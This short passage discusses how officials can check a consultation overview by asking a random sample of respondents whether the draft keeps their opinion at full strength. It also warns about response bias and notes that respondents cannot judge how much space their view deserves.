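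For a consultation overview, officials could send the draft to a random sample of respondents and ask whether it includes their opinion at its original strength. Someone who wrote "scrap the charge" would notice if the draft said only that some residents had reservations. People who care most are the most likely to reply to a second request, so officials should report how many people on each side replied. Respondents can't judge whether the overview gave their view the right amount of space, because they can't tell how many others share it.
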